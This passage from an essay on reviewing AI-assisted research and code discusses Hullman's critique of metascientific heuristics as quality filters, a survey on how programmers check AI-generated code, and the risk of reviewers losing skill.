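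A list can also give reviewers a new set of surface features to trust. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, makes this argument about AI tools for reviewing research papers. She accepts "integrity filtering", which checks that a paper is what it claims to be, for example that its references exist and its code reproduces the reported numbers. She objects to treating other detectable features as measures of scientific quality, such as preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data) or whether a result replicates (appears again in new data).

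Hullman explains that replication can mislead reviewers in both directions. If test questions have leaked into an AI model's training data, the model may beat its rivals every time without being more capable. A real improvement may fail to replicate if the test is too small or noisy. She also calculates, from a model fitted to psychology studies, that knowing whether a result replicated helps a reviewer judge how strong the effect is relative to the noise, but not whether the paper has the effect's direction right.

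Authors also respond to whatever reviewers reward. If a tool favours papers with preregistered plans, researchers may put more effort into plans and less into better theories, which are harder to detect. Hullman doesn't think leaving the final decision to a person solves this, because reviewers who are short of time tend to rely on the flags. She asks why the average reviewer should know how to use a flag if the tool's developers can't explain what it is evidence of.

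Hullman proposes stating what each feature is supposed to indicate, what decision it should affect and when it fails. She also wants reviewers to see examples of rigorous work that a feature wrongly casts doubt on and of questionable work that it fails to flag. For the checklist item "the change includes tests", the examples could be a sound change with few tests and the YAML importer described earlier, which was vulnerable despite its many tests. She argues for this approach but doesn't test whether such examples improve reviewers' decisions.

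Some checklist items are easier to satisfy with polished writing than others. A fluent paragraph is enough for "The author discusses the theorem's conditions," but "The theorem's conditions hold here" is harder to fake because the reviewer has to verify it. A checklist of items like the second will take longer to complete, but authors can't satisfy it by improving the presentation alone.

### Losing the skill to review

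Retraining also helps only if reviewers can still follow the work once they know where to look. People who leave most of their programming to an AI may lose that ability, or never acquire it. To spot the fault in the YAML importer, for example, a reviewer has to know the library, and programmers often learn a library by using it themselves.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, 93.1% said an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they did not understand, and 99.1% said they had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully were less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68) and reported fewer such bugs (−0.53).

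These answers are consistent with a loss of skill, but they don't show one. The survey relies on self-reports, and better programmers may read more carefully. To find out whether reviewing skill declines, researchers would have to test the same people over several years.

Regular practice may help people stay good at spotting errors. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that security officers need both initial and recurrent training to reach and maintain high detection rates. Officers learn to recognise bombs without building them, so code reviewers may not need to write all their own code. But officers look for an object in a picture, while code reviewers have to work out what a program will do, and they may learn to do that partly by writing programs.

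A sensible precaution is to have reviewers repair the faults they find in practice sessions, as the Auckland students did, and to keep writing some code without AI. This probably matters most for people who start their careers with coding agents. In the survey, only 1.7% of respondents disagreed that junior programmers who rely heavily on AI will build a fragile understanding of their code.
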